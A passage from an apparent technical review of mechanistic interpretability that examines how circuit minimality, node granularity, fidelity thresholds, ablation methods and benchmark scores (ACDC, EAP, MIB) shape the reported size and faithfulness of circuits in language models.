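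With both constants present, they cancel and the output is right. With only one of them, the output is off by one and counts as completely wrong. Niels and Iván apply the three criteria from Wang and colleagues to every non-empty circuit:

| Circuit | F | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, −1, +1} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A, −1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| {A, +1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |
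| {−1, +1} | 0 | No | No | No |
| {A} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {−1} | 0 | No | No | No |
| {+1} | 0 | No | No | No |

The full network passes all three tests, although two of its three nodes, the constants −1 and +1, cancel each other out. Removing −1 alone lowers F from 1 to 0, so −1 has the highest possible minimality score, as does +1. The circuit {A} also passes all three tests, so they provide no basis for preferring it. If the two constants were slightly noisy, {A} would be more faithful than the full network, but the full network would still count as minimal.

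The circuit {A, −1} counts as minimal because removing −1 changes the score a great deal, even though the change is an improvement. It also counts as incomplete, and the way to make it complete is to remove a node.

Merging the two constants into one node, O, which always outputs zero, gives the full circuit {A, O}. Removing O leaves F at 1 if A is present and at 0 if A is absent, so O fails the test for every possible K, the set of nodes ablated beforehand. The network and its computation are the same as before, but the coarse circuit is not minimal and the fine one is. Niels and Iván point out that these verdicts should be reversed. Finer nodes let the superfluous constants pass the test here, although they expose a removable part when the four-valued variable is split into a high bit and a low bit.

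Niels and Iván also describe a split that is supposed to have the opposite effect, making a minimal circuit non-minimal at a finer grain. It keeps −1 and +1 separate but adds a fourth node, Σ, which sums them and passes the total to the output. Removing Σ removes both constants at once and leaves the output correct. However, when they give their verdict, they call the circuit minimal, apparently by mistake.

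The intended verdict is correct only if the researcher removes single nodes from the intact circuit, as local minimality requires. Wang and colleagues' criterion lets K be any set of other nodes, so K can contain −1. Removing K then makes the output off by one, and removing Σ as well corrects it, which raises F from 0 to 1. Σ therefore passes with the highest possible score. The four-node circuit is minimal by this criterion, although it now has three surplus nodes instead of two.

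Σ does help a search that removes nodes one at a time. In the three-node graph, greedy removal cannot discard either constant and stops with all three nodes. In the four-node graph, a search that starts at the output reaches Σ first and discards it without loss. The constants then have no route to the output, so the search discards them too and ends with {A}. The search's result depends on whether a single node carries the cancelled total, and a finer graph may or may not include such a node.

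The example depends on zero ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which would replace each constant with itself, so both nodes would fail the test. But cancelling nodes can also vary with the input. If one outputs r(x) and the other outputs −r(x), replacing either with its average or with its value on another input leaves an error in the sum. Both nodes then pass, and the merged node still fails.

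In theory, anyone can make a superfluous node pass this way. If a node's output o does not affect the task, replacing the node with two that output o + c and −c, for some large c, will make each look essential under zero ablation. Researchers who use a network's own units can't choose c, but the outputs of those units may still cancel. A head's output is the sum of its 64 neurons' contributions, and large contributions can add up to almost nothing. The head would then fail the minimality test, while many of its neurons would pass.

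### Testing every subset

Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should calculate the minimality score for every subset of nodes, not only for single nodes. One way to write this is to require, for every non-empty set S ⊆ C, some K ⊆ C∖S for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ S)) − F(C∖K)|

is high. This repairs their example. When S contains both constants, K can only be empty or {A}, and the score is zero either way, so the full network fails. The circuit {A, −1} also fails, because removing both of its nodes leaves F at 0. Only {A} passes.

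The repair takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has about 2.5 trillion combinations of S and K, compared with about 870 million when S is a single head. The repair also doesn't rule out redundancy. A circuit with two duplicate chains still passes, because for any S a researcher can choose K so that one chain works before S is removed and neither works afterwards.

Even with the repair, the verdict depends on how finely the nodes are divided. Suppose the task needs both parts of a head, p and q, and a second head, R, can replace p but not q. With whole heads as nodes, R fails the test, because removing it makes no difference while the first head is present, and R is useless without the first head. With p and q as separate nodes, a researcher can ablate p alone, and R then becomes essential. Every subset of {p, q, R} passes the test, so splitting a head has again turned a non-minimal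 circuit into a minimal one. Here, unlike in the case of the cancelling constants, the verdict from the finer nodes is arguably better, since R really is a backup for part of the first head.

Subset-minimality, which requires that no smaller circuit inside C be faithful, avoids this reversal. If a coarse circuit contains a smaller faithful circuit D, the parts of D's nodes form a smaller faithful circuit in the finer graph, provided that ablating all the parts of a node has the same effect as ablating the node. Splitting nodes therefore can't make a failing circuit pass, though it can make a passing circuit fail, as it should when the finer nodes reveal something superfluous. However, subset-minimality does reject backups, as the duplicate chains showed.

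### Different edges, same computation

Irrelevant units can pass a test when their effects cancel. Makou and colleagues studied another kind of surplus, in which a circuit specifies one set of edges although a different set would do the same work. In their task, the model is given five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the same five words again, and has to copy the target. In four conditions, all the words in a sequence come from a single frequency band, defined by how often words occur in Pythia's training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands. The rule is the same in every condition, so differences between the circuits cannot come from differences in the task.

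They used ACDC to find 75 circuits, three per condition in each of five Pythia models. The circuits differ considerably. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different bands share on average 37 percent of the edges that appear in either. Two circuits from the same band, found with freshly sampled words, share only 39 percent, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

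Several tests suggest that the circuits nevertheless do the same thing:

- Edges that ACDC selected in only one condition raise accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 percent as much as in their own, when added to the edges common to all five.
- In the four larger models, the edges that occur in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99 percent of the accuracy that separates the common edges from the full circuit.
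- In the same four models, copying the residual stream at the last token from one example to another makes the model output the first example's answer at least 94 percent of the time. It makes almost no difference whether the two examples come from the same band.

Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. To check that their method could detect real specialization, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorized answer. They first confirmed by ablation that the two rules depend on different components. In all six models that passed this check, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

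This affects what a size penalty can achieve. ACDC's circuits are necessary in the sense that removing all of a circuit's edges from the full model reduces accuracy to almost zero. But an edge found in one run may be missing from an equally good circuit found in the next. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appear in all three circuits from a band. A list of about 2,250 edges for that model therefore includes a choice among interchangeable routes, which is more detail than the behaviour requires. Pruning can't remove this detail, because it can only delete edges and can't record that either of two routes would work.

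The heads seem more stable than the edges. The edges common to all conditions touch between 48 and 91 percent of the circuits' nodes, including most of the heads known to copy. In Pythia-1.4b, they touch all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer. A coarser description, based on heads and their roles, would therefore leave out much of the variation between runs.

### Counting edges but keeping nodes

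Makou and colleagues also found that researchers can test a circuit at one level of detail and count its parts at another. They distinguish two ways to run a circuit made of edges. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal values, and every other edge carries a corrupted one. In source-level evaluation, any node with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps the normal values on all of its outgoing edges. If ACDC selects three of a head's 100 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation restores those three, while source-level evaluation restores all 100.

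For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy ranges from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The gap grows from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m to 85 in Pythia-1.4b. Whole circuits, which these figures don't cover, have much less room for improvement. In Pythia-1.4b, they already reach an accuracy of 0.88 at the edge level.

According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the source level. If such a study reports its circuit's size in edges, it combines the size of a small circuit with the accuracy of a larger one. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, with source-level scores as an upper bound. A simpler rule would be to count whatever the test leaves running. A circuit can legitimately be described as nodes with all their edges, but its size is then the number of nodes or the full number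 of edges between them.

Makou and colleagues compare their result with causal emergence, the idea from Hoel and colleagues (2013) that a coarse description of a system can sometimes capture its causal structure more effectively than a fine one. Makou and colleagues argue that source-level evaluation similarly groups many equivalent sets of edges into what looks like one faithful circuit. Hoel and colleagues consider the loss of detail useful because it helps to identify the scale at which causes work most effectively, but Makou and colleagues consider it harmful in circuit evaluation because it hides whether a circuit is unique.

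The comparison with causal emergence is loose, because there a coarse variable stands for a group of finer states and the system itself does not change. Source-level evaluation changes the system by restoring connections that the circuit had left out. Those connections produce the higher accuracy, so the gain does not show that the coarser description is a better account of the same circuit. The interchangeable edge sets are closer to causal emergence, because a single description could cover many fine-grained variants that behave alike.

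The evidence also has limits, most of which Makou and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from one family of models, one main task and one kind of variation, word frequency. A second study, on subject-verb agreement, also found different edges with similar function, but did not repeat the source-level comparison. Depending on the model, the main test can miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, and treats each head as a whole. Circuits that look interchangeable at this level of detail might still differ in the token positions where they use an edge or in what passes along it.

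### What finer units reveal

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked at what passes along the edges. Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends from one token to another. Before normalization, the head's score for attending from token d to token s is

Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s),

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens. Each k is a separate channel. It multiplies the amount of direction uₖ at token d by the amount of direction vₖ at token s, with weight σₖ. A signal is what one earlier component writes in one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

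GPT-2 small's circuits for the indirect-object task depend on whether the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John gave") or second ("John and Mary … John gave"). The circuits for the two orders form separate clusters. Both use head 9.9, one of the name movers, but it receives very different signals in the two cases. When the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. This feature can't pick out the indirect object when it comes first, and the model then relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

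A list of heads doesn't show this difference, because head 9.9 is on the list for both orders and a minimality test would keep it for both. mGPT, a multilingual model, likewise processes prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with many of the same components but partly different signals. Circuits for more closely related languages are more alike, though this finding is based on only six pairs of languages.

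Franco and colleagues found the same head taking part in different computations, which is almost the reverse of Makou and colleagues' finding that different edges carry out the same computation. But the two studies used different tests. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not check whether a circuit from one type of prompt also works on another, so some of the differences between signals may not matter to the output. The labels for the signals are also uncertain, because a language model wrote and judged them and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of interpretability.

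Node counts in the new units are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 26. ACC++ circuits for this task in GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 edges, while those from an earlier version of the method average 205 nodes and 639 edges. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, so a component must sometimes count as several nodes, presumably because it acts at several tokens.

Finer units can also show whether a circuit is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits of heads and MLP layers with circuits of individual MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers kept the 10 percent of units with the highest importance scores, which is 23 to 119 heads and MLP layers, or about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the examples. The figures below are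 for EAP-IG, one of the paper's two scoring methods.

| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits are consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to the task. Ablating the arithmetic circuit, for instance, tends to damage an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit would. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP layers. An MLP layer like this can easily pass a minimality test because the task fails without it, but many other tasks fail without it too. The component circuit doesn't identify which part of the layer this task uses.

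Neuron circuits are far more specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Some of their specificity may reflect size, because the neurons that recur are a much smaller share of the network, so ablating them does less general damage. The indirect-object task is an exception, where ablating the neuron circuit does not reduce accuracy. Preliminary results for circuits of learned features in one model are similar to those for neurons, so switching to units meant to be more interpretable may not help.

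Seth and colleagues compared the two grains in Llama-3.2-1B, and their results show that a finer grain can also expose errors in the discovery method. They ran each indirect-object circuit twice, replacing everything outside it first with corrupted values and then with zeros. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted inputs.

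| Units | Method | Score with corrupted values | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| Neurons | EAP | 0.893 | −0.350 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.241 |

All four circuits keep 70 percent of their units. Three score above zero in both tests, but the neuron circuit from EAP scores below zero in the second, because it ranks the wrong name above the right one when everything else is set to zero. Seth and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG's averaging of gradients matters most at a fine grain, where single gradients are noisiest. When the unit is a whole head, the method keeps or removes all the head's neurons together, so it cannot rank them wrongly. The result comes from one model, one task and one run, but it means that a poor score for a neuron circuit may come from a bad ranking of the neurons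 rather than a lack of small circuits at that grain.

The list of candidate nodes also affects comparisons with published circuits. In GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues tested contextual decomposition, which tracks how much of each activation comes from a given component. Of the 15 nodes it ranked highest for the indirect-object task, 12 were MLP layers and none was among the 15 heads they used to represent the published circuit. Yet the method's full circuit scored 0.894 when everything outside it was set to corrupted values and 1.000 when everything outside it was set to zero. A circuit that relies on MLP layers is unlikely to match one whose candidates were all attention heads.

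## How the fidelity requirement sets circuit size

Even with a fixed list of nodes, the size of the smallest circuit depends on how closely it has to match the full model. Let D(C) be the distance between the model's behaviour and that of a circuit C, with everything outside C ablated. The smallest acceptable circuit then has

n(ε) = min { |C| : D(C) ≤ ε }

units, where ε is the fidelity threshold. Raising ε can only lower n(ε) or leave it unchanged, and once ε reaches D(∅), the empty circuit is acceptable and n(ε) is zero. A published circuit size is therefore one point on a curve, and a different ablation or measure of distance gives a different curve.

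Researchers often choose the target faithfulness by convention. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common procedure, which ranks edges by estimated importance and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches the target, generally at least 80 percent. Nothing about a task makes 80 percent a better target than 70 or 95.

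### How quickly circuits shrink

A sweep by Makou and colleagues shows how steep the curve can be. They ran ACDC on their word-copying task with 11 values of its per-edge threshold τ between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. They had no reference circuit for this task in the Pythia models, so they judged each value by the size and fidelity of the circuit it produced. They discarded a value if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. They also required the circuit to have at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy, a KL divergence below 0.5 and a size within an expected range. A reviewer then chose by hand one of the remaining values for each model.

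They also recorded the circuit's size at the next value of τ on either side:

| Model | Chosen τ | Edges at the next lower τ | Edges at the chosen τ | Edges at the next higher τ | KL divergence at the chosen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.00158 | 590 | 436 | 295 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.00063 | 2,138 | 1,396 | 904 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.00025 | 5,949 | 3,444 | 2,073 | 0.29 |
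| Pythia-1b | 0.00158 | 1,425 | 939 | 551 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.00063 | 3,770 | 2,097 | 1,197 | 0.50 |

One step changes the size by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, and the two steps together by a factor of 2.0 to 3.1. There is no plateau in this range that would mark a natural circuit size.

The choice of τ can change which model appears to have the smaller circuit. The graphs of Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of edges, but the reviewer chose a different τ for each model, giving circuits of 3,444 edges for Pythia-410m and 2,097 for Pythia-1.4b. When τ is 0.00063 for both, each circuit has about 2,100 edges. When τ is 0.00025 for both, the larger model has the larger circuit, with 3,770 edges against 3,444. Equal values of τ do not guarantee equal fidelity, so none of these comparisons shows which model needs more edges.

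Makou and colleagues' main conclusion, that circuits found with common and rare words are interchangeable, is less sensitive to the threshold τ. They measure interchangeability as the ratio of a circuit's accuracy on the other word groups to its accuracy on its own group. Moving τ one step in either direction changed that ratio by at most 5.5 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues instead fix the fidelity and look for the smallest circuit that achieves it. For their weight-sparse models, the target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86 percent. They also varied this target and found that they could make circuits as accurate as they liked by including more edges. The roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size between the dense and sparse models held at every target, so it depends less on the choice of target than the size of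 any one circuit does.

The sizes also depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to tune the settings, and report that results were poor at first and improved dramatically towards the end. A reported minimum is therefore an upper bound that more searching might lower. The researchers also rescale and shift each pruned model's logits to reduce its loss, which lets a circuit reach the target with fewer nodes, but they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

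Earlier work on learned features shows that a readable circuit can be far from faithful. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies sentence openings with two possible structures. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. The circuit nodes are features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a component's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

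In Pythia-70m, Hanna and Mueller kept every feature with an estimated effect above 0.1 on the difference in probability between the two continuations. This left 65 features for sentences like the one above and 155 for another type, few enough to label by hand. A faithfulness score of 1 would match the full model, but the smaller circuit scored 3.48, greatly overshooting the model's preference, and the larger one scored only 0.20. They report that getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2-2b, so they claim to have described only the most influential features, not the whole mechanism.

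### One threshold at two grains

The effect of the fidelity threshold also depends on how finely the model is divided into components. Suppose that ablating a head raises D by 0.10 and the threshold is 0.01, so the head stays in the circuit. A researcher then divides the head into 64 channels, the number in a GPT-2 small head. If the channels contribute equally and their effects add up, ablating one channel raises D by 0.10/64, or about 0.0016, which is below the threshold.

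The number of channels removed depends on whether the threshold limits the increase in D from each removal or the total increase. A per-removal rule removes a channel if that removal alone raises D by less than 0.01. Every channel qualifies, so the rule removes all 64 and raises D by 0.10, the same increase that was too large to accept when the head was a single node. A rule on the total removes a channel only if D stays below 0.01 after all the removals so far. Six removals bring D to 0.0094 and a seventh would bring it to 0.0109, so this rule removes 6 channels and keeps 58.

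| Equal parts | Cost of removing one | Parts kept by a rule on added cost | Parts kept by a rule on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.0063 | 0 | 15 |
| 64 | 0.0016 | 0 | 58 |

If removing a head reduces fidelity by c and the head has m equal parts, the rule on added fidelity loss removes all of them once m exceeds c/τ, which is 10 here. With many parts, the rule on total fidelity loss removes about τ/c of them, or 10 percent, however finely the researcher divides the head.

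The original ACDC algorithm, by Conmy and colleagues, applies τ to the rise in KL divergence from each removal. It would therefore keep this head if it were treated as one unit, but delete all of it if it were split into 64. Makou and colleagues state a different rule, which removes an edge only if the resulting circuit's KL divergence is itself below τ. But their KL divergences in the table above are between 150 and 1,100 times τ, so their software presumably applied the original rule.

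A fixed penalty per unit has the same effect as the rule on added loss. With a penalty of 0.01, keeping the whole head as one unit adds 0.01 and avoids a loss of 0.10, while keeping 64 channels as separate units adds 0.64 to avoid the same loss. Methods that prune down to a target, such as a loss of 0.15 or a faithfulness of 80 percent, limit the total loss of fidelity instead. But that limit applies to the whole network, so how much of one head survives depends on which other nodes the search removes first.

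In practice, the effects of removing channels are rarely additive. For small disturbances, the KL divergence D grows roughly with the square of the disturbance, so removing k of the 64 channels might raise D by 0.10 × (k/64)². The rule that limits the increase from each removal still removes every channel, because even the last removal raises D by only 0.0031. The rule that limits the total increase now removes 20 channels and keeps 44.

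Splitting a node into channels does no harm if only a few of them contribute. If removing each of four channels adds 0.025 to the error and removing the other 60 adds nothing, both rules correctly keep the four and remove the rest. But when a contribution is spread thinly over many channels, the rule on added error removes it even though the behaviour needs it, because no single channel's share reaches the threshold. Dividing the threshold by 64 would prevent this in the 64-channel example, but the nodes of a real network do not all split into the same number of parts.

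*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* proposes replacing hand-picked cutoffs with a statistical method. The method selects edges by their marginal contribution, using one threshold for the whole network and a significance test that limits the chance of false selections. This would make the choice of circuit easier to reproduce, but the method may also miss contributions that are spread over many edges, because it still judges edges by their marginal contribution.

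### Scoring a method at many sizes

A benchmark for discovery methods needs a way to compare them without favouring one threshold. Mueller and colleagues do this in MIB by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. Let C_k be the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share k of the edges, and let f be faithfulness, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. They define two scores:

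CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when a method finds nodes and edges that help the model give the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains that CMD measures whether circuits favor the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. A circuit that leaves out the negative name mover heads may favor that answer more strongly than the full model does, which would improve CPR and worsen CMD.

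Mueller and colleagues separated the two scores because researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for both aims. They recommend CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including the parts that lower its performance. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method can get a worse CMD score for correctly finding those parts. A method that ranks nodes by the absolute size of their effect includes strongly negative nodes early, which lowers the faithfulness of the small circuits and raises CMD.

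Mueller and colleagues compare circuits of different grains by converting their sizes to edge counts. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and each of the d numbers in a node's output counts as 1/d of those edges. This conversion, which a plain size penalty lacks, is a convention, and it affects the results. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 when it selects edges and 0.38 when it selects nodes. Mueller and colleagues think the node circuits do poorly because each node brings in so many edges.

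Integrating over circuit sizes removes the need to choose a threshold, but requires choosing how much weight each size gets. These formulas weight every percentage point of edges equally, so half of the score comes from circuits that contain more than half the model, and only 1 percent comes from circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges. Suppose one method finds a perfect circuit with 0.1 percent of the edges, and another recovers nothing until it has 1 percent, at which point its circuit is also perfect. The second circuit is ten times as large, but the CMD scores differ by less than 0.01, and Mueller and colleagues report them to two decimal places. The benchmark therefore reveals little about how small a circuit can be. Mueller and colleagues describe their version of minimality as useful mainly for comparing methods, not as an absolute measure.

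The benchmark also shows how much the ablation matters. These are CMD scores for edge attribution patching on the indirect-object task, with a random ranking for comparison:

| Values substituted during discovery | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| From a counterfactual input | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Averages | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.75 | 0.74 |

In GPT-2 small, switching the ablation from counterfactual values to averages makes the score almost ten times worse, with the same model, task and method. Part of the difference arises because Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with counterfactual values, which favours circuits found the same way. A small circuit that looks faithful under one ablation may need many more edges to look equally faithful under another.

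### What a weak measure hides

A good faithfulness score does not rule out superfluous parts. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three circuits, each with 5 percent of the model's edges: one for addition, one for remembering which object is in which box, and one for an even mixture of the two tasks. The addition circuit's faithfulness score was 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit also scored 0.92 on addition, and it scored 0.70 on boxes. Only 43 percent of the mixed circuit's edges also appear in the addition circuit. This suggests that addition needs far fewer edges than the addition circuit contains.

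A weak measure can also let the size penalty remove parts the model needs. The clearest evidence comes from a researcher who replicated Gao and colleagues' experiments on small models trained on simple stories. The researcher used three language tasks and counted circuit size in nodes. On two tasks, the replication confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

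Gao and colleagues replace each ablated node with its mean over the training text. In the replication, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. One task is to continue a sentence such as "when Leo smiled," with "he" or "she" to match the name. Circuits for this task had about 10 nodes under zero ablation and about 100 under mean ablation. The researcher used zero ablation for the remaining experiments because it gave a better trade-off between size and loss. They later regretted the choice because the larger circuits may have been more faithful.

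#### A circuit for a nonsense task

The researcher then changed the correct answers to nonsense, making the right word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, meaning it gave the "right" word a probability above 95 percent. The nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, so circuit size gives some information about what the model has learned. But the model had no reason to learn this rule, and the search created it just by choosing which nodes to switch off.

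The loss in this experiment compares the circuit's output with answers the researcher wrote, not with the full model's output. A measure such as KL divergence from the full model's output would rule out the nonsense circuit, because the full model does not continue these sentences that way. But a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different computation.

#### Missing attention and changed roles

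On the ordinary pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still succeeds because the nodes that supply the information the head copies respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Averaging over the whole sentence therefore gives nearly the same result as looking only at the name.

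In this case, the size penalty removed a real part of the mechanism, and the loss did not reflect the removal. In the terms of the Sophie the pigeon example, the circuit no longer includes enough of the cause. An explanation based on it would leave out how the model finds the name, which is most of what an attention head does.

Some nodes also behave differently after pruning. In one circuit, a node that responds positively to male names in the full model responds negatively to female names in the pruned one. In another, a node tracks the gender of the first name only after pruning. In a third, a node identifies questions in the pruned model but not in the full one. A researcher who labelled these nodes by their activations in the pruned model would describe functions they don't have in the full model.

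#### Seventy-seven circuits for one task

In another task, each sentence contains two names and ends with a pronoun that must match the gender of the first. The researcher pruned only on sentences whose names had opposite genders, where a circuit can succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The second method gives the wrong answer when both names have the same gender.

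The full model completed 89 percent of the opposite-gender sentences correctly and 81 percent of the same-gender ones, so it cannot depend on the shortcut alone. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs, the loss fell below 0.15, the same figure as Gao and colleagues' usual target. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they kept the shortcut and lost the rule the model mainly uses.

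All 77 circuits passed the same fidelity requirement on the same kind of sentence, yet some generalize in opposite ways. If a circuit that uses a shortcut needs fewer nodes, a size penalty will favour it. Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning data would make the shortcut fail, but the researcher would need to know what to look for before adding them.

#### Amplified signals

Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a component reads it, may partly explain how so few nodes can achieve a low loss. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole stream has size 50. After rescaling, the signal is 10/50 = 0.2. If pruning leaves only two of these nodes, they contribute 2, but if it also reduces the stream to size 10, the rescaled signal is still 2/10 = 0.2. The circuit then seems to reproduce the full signal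 with a fifth of the nodes.

The replication found that pruning shrinks the residual stream before the last normalization, which then amplifies the remaining signal. To prevent this amplification, the researcher recorded the scaling factors in the full model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, with the factor fixed at 50, the two remaining nodes produce a signal of 2/50 = 0.04. With the full model's scaling factors, circuits were much larger at the same loss.

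However, freezing the scales did not reliably make circuits more faithful. Circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The researcher still considers freezing the right procedure, but notes that all 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned settings, which may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other.

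### Stricter tests

The researcher concludes that these results show a flaw in the pruning method but do not show that training models with sparse weights is a mistake. It is not yet known whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a better measure of faithfulness. The results also come from small models, and all except the comparison of ablations rely on zero ablation, which Gao and colleagues did not use. More broadly, the researcher advises against judging methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given loss, because improving that trade-off can make explanations more misleading.

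The researcher also tried to check faithfulness directly. They ranked nodes by how much the loss rises when each is ablated in the full model, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and may only keep later activations in their normal range, so the researcher did not consider this a fair test either.

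Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that their circuits reflect the full model. Deleting a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damages performance on the task. They also used their circuit for closing nested lists to predict new mistakes. This circuit averages a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two brackets instead of one, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make it use one bracket instead of two. Both predictions were correct, and the second held in the unpruned model. Such predictions test a circuit on inputs that weren't used in pruning, but Gao and colleagues report them only for this circuit.

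They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. This method replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the researchers' explanation implies the change should not matter, then checks that the output stays the same. The replication's author thinks causal scrubbing is the right direction but may be too strict.

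The replication drew a suggestion from another researcher, who had seen similar problems when pruning very large graphs. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can ablate a set of important nodes whose effects cancel in exactly the way needed to produce the desired output. The proposed remedy is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once. Researchers should instead ablate random subsets of the outside nodes, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. In its strictest form, this requires

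D(C ∪ S) ≤ ε for every set S of nodes outside C,

whereas the usual test checks only the case where S is empty.

Under this requirement, no circuit can pass on the nonsense task unless the full model does that task too, because C ∪ S is the full model when S contains every node outside C. The requirement also makes faithfulness monotonic. If C passes, every larger circuit containing C passes, because the test of C already covers all of their tests. By Hadad and colleagues' result, a single greedy pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit.

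Checking every subset S is impossible in a large network, so researchers have to sample subsets or train an adversary to find harmful ones. The researcher who made the suggestion adds that the adversary needs restrictions, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on particular inputs. One restriction is to make the adversary choose the same nodes for a batch of inputs.

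The replication cited earlier studies in which masking alone made vision models with random weights perform well. One reader, who did not find the original results alarming, replied that anyone who searches through enough random scraps of metal will eventually find a usable screw, and that this doesn't make the shape of a real screw uninformative. The reader also thought the studies were examples of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that learn well by themselves, but withdrew that point after learning that the masked networks had no further training. The screw analogy still partly holds, since a search that can find a circuit for a nonsense task may also find a real mechanism, but you cannot tell from a low loss which one it has found.

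A stricter test can also require a larger circuit. In the earlier network, node A does the task and two other nodes output the constants −1 and +1, which cancel out. Under zero ablation, A alone passes the usual test but fails the adversarial one, because restoring only −1 makes the output wrong. Only the full network passes the adversarial test. If the two constants instead form a single node that always outputs zero, restoring that node changes nothing, so A alone passes both tests.

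## Grouping components into coarser variables

Merging the two constants into a single node changed the result, even though the network stayed the same. Researchers make similar mergers whenever they explain a circuit, but usually after measuring it, so the mergers don't affect the scores.

### From 26 heads to three steps

Wang and colleagues sort their 26 heads into seven classes. Three of these match the steps of a simple algorithm: duplicate token heads find the repeated name, S-inhibition heads rule it out, and name movers output the other name. The remaining classes support, oppose or back up these steps. The three steps explain how the model solves the task in far less detail than a list of 26 heads would.

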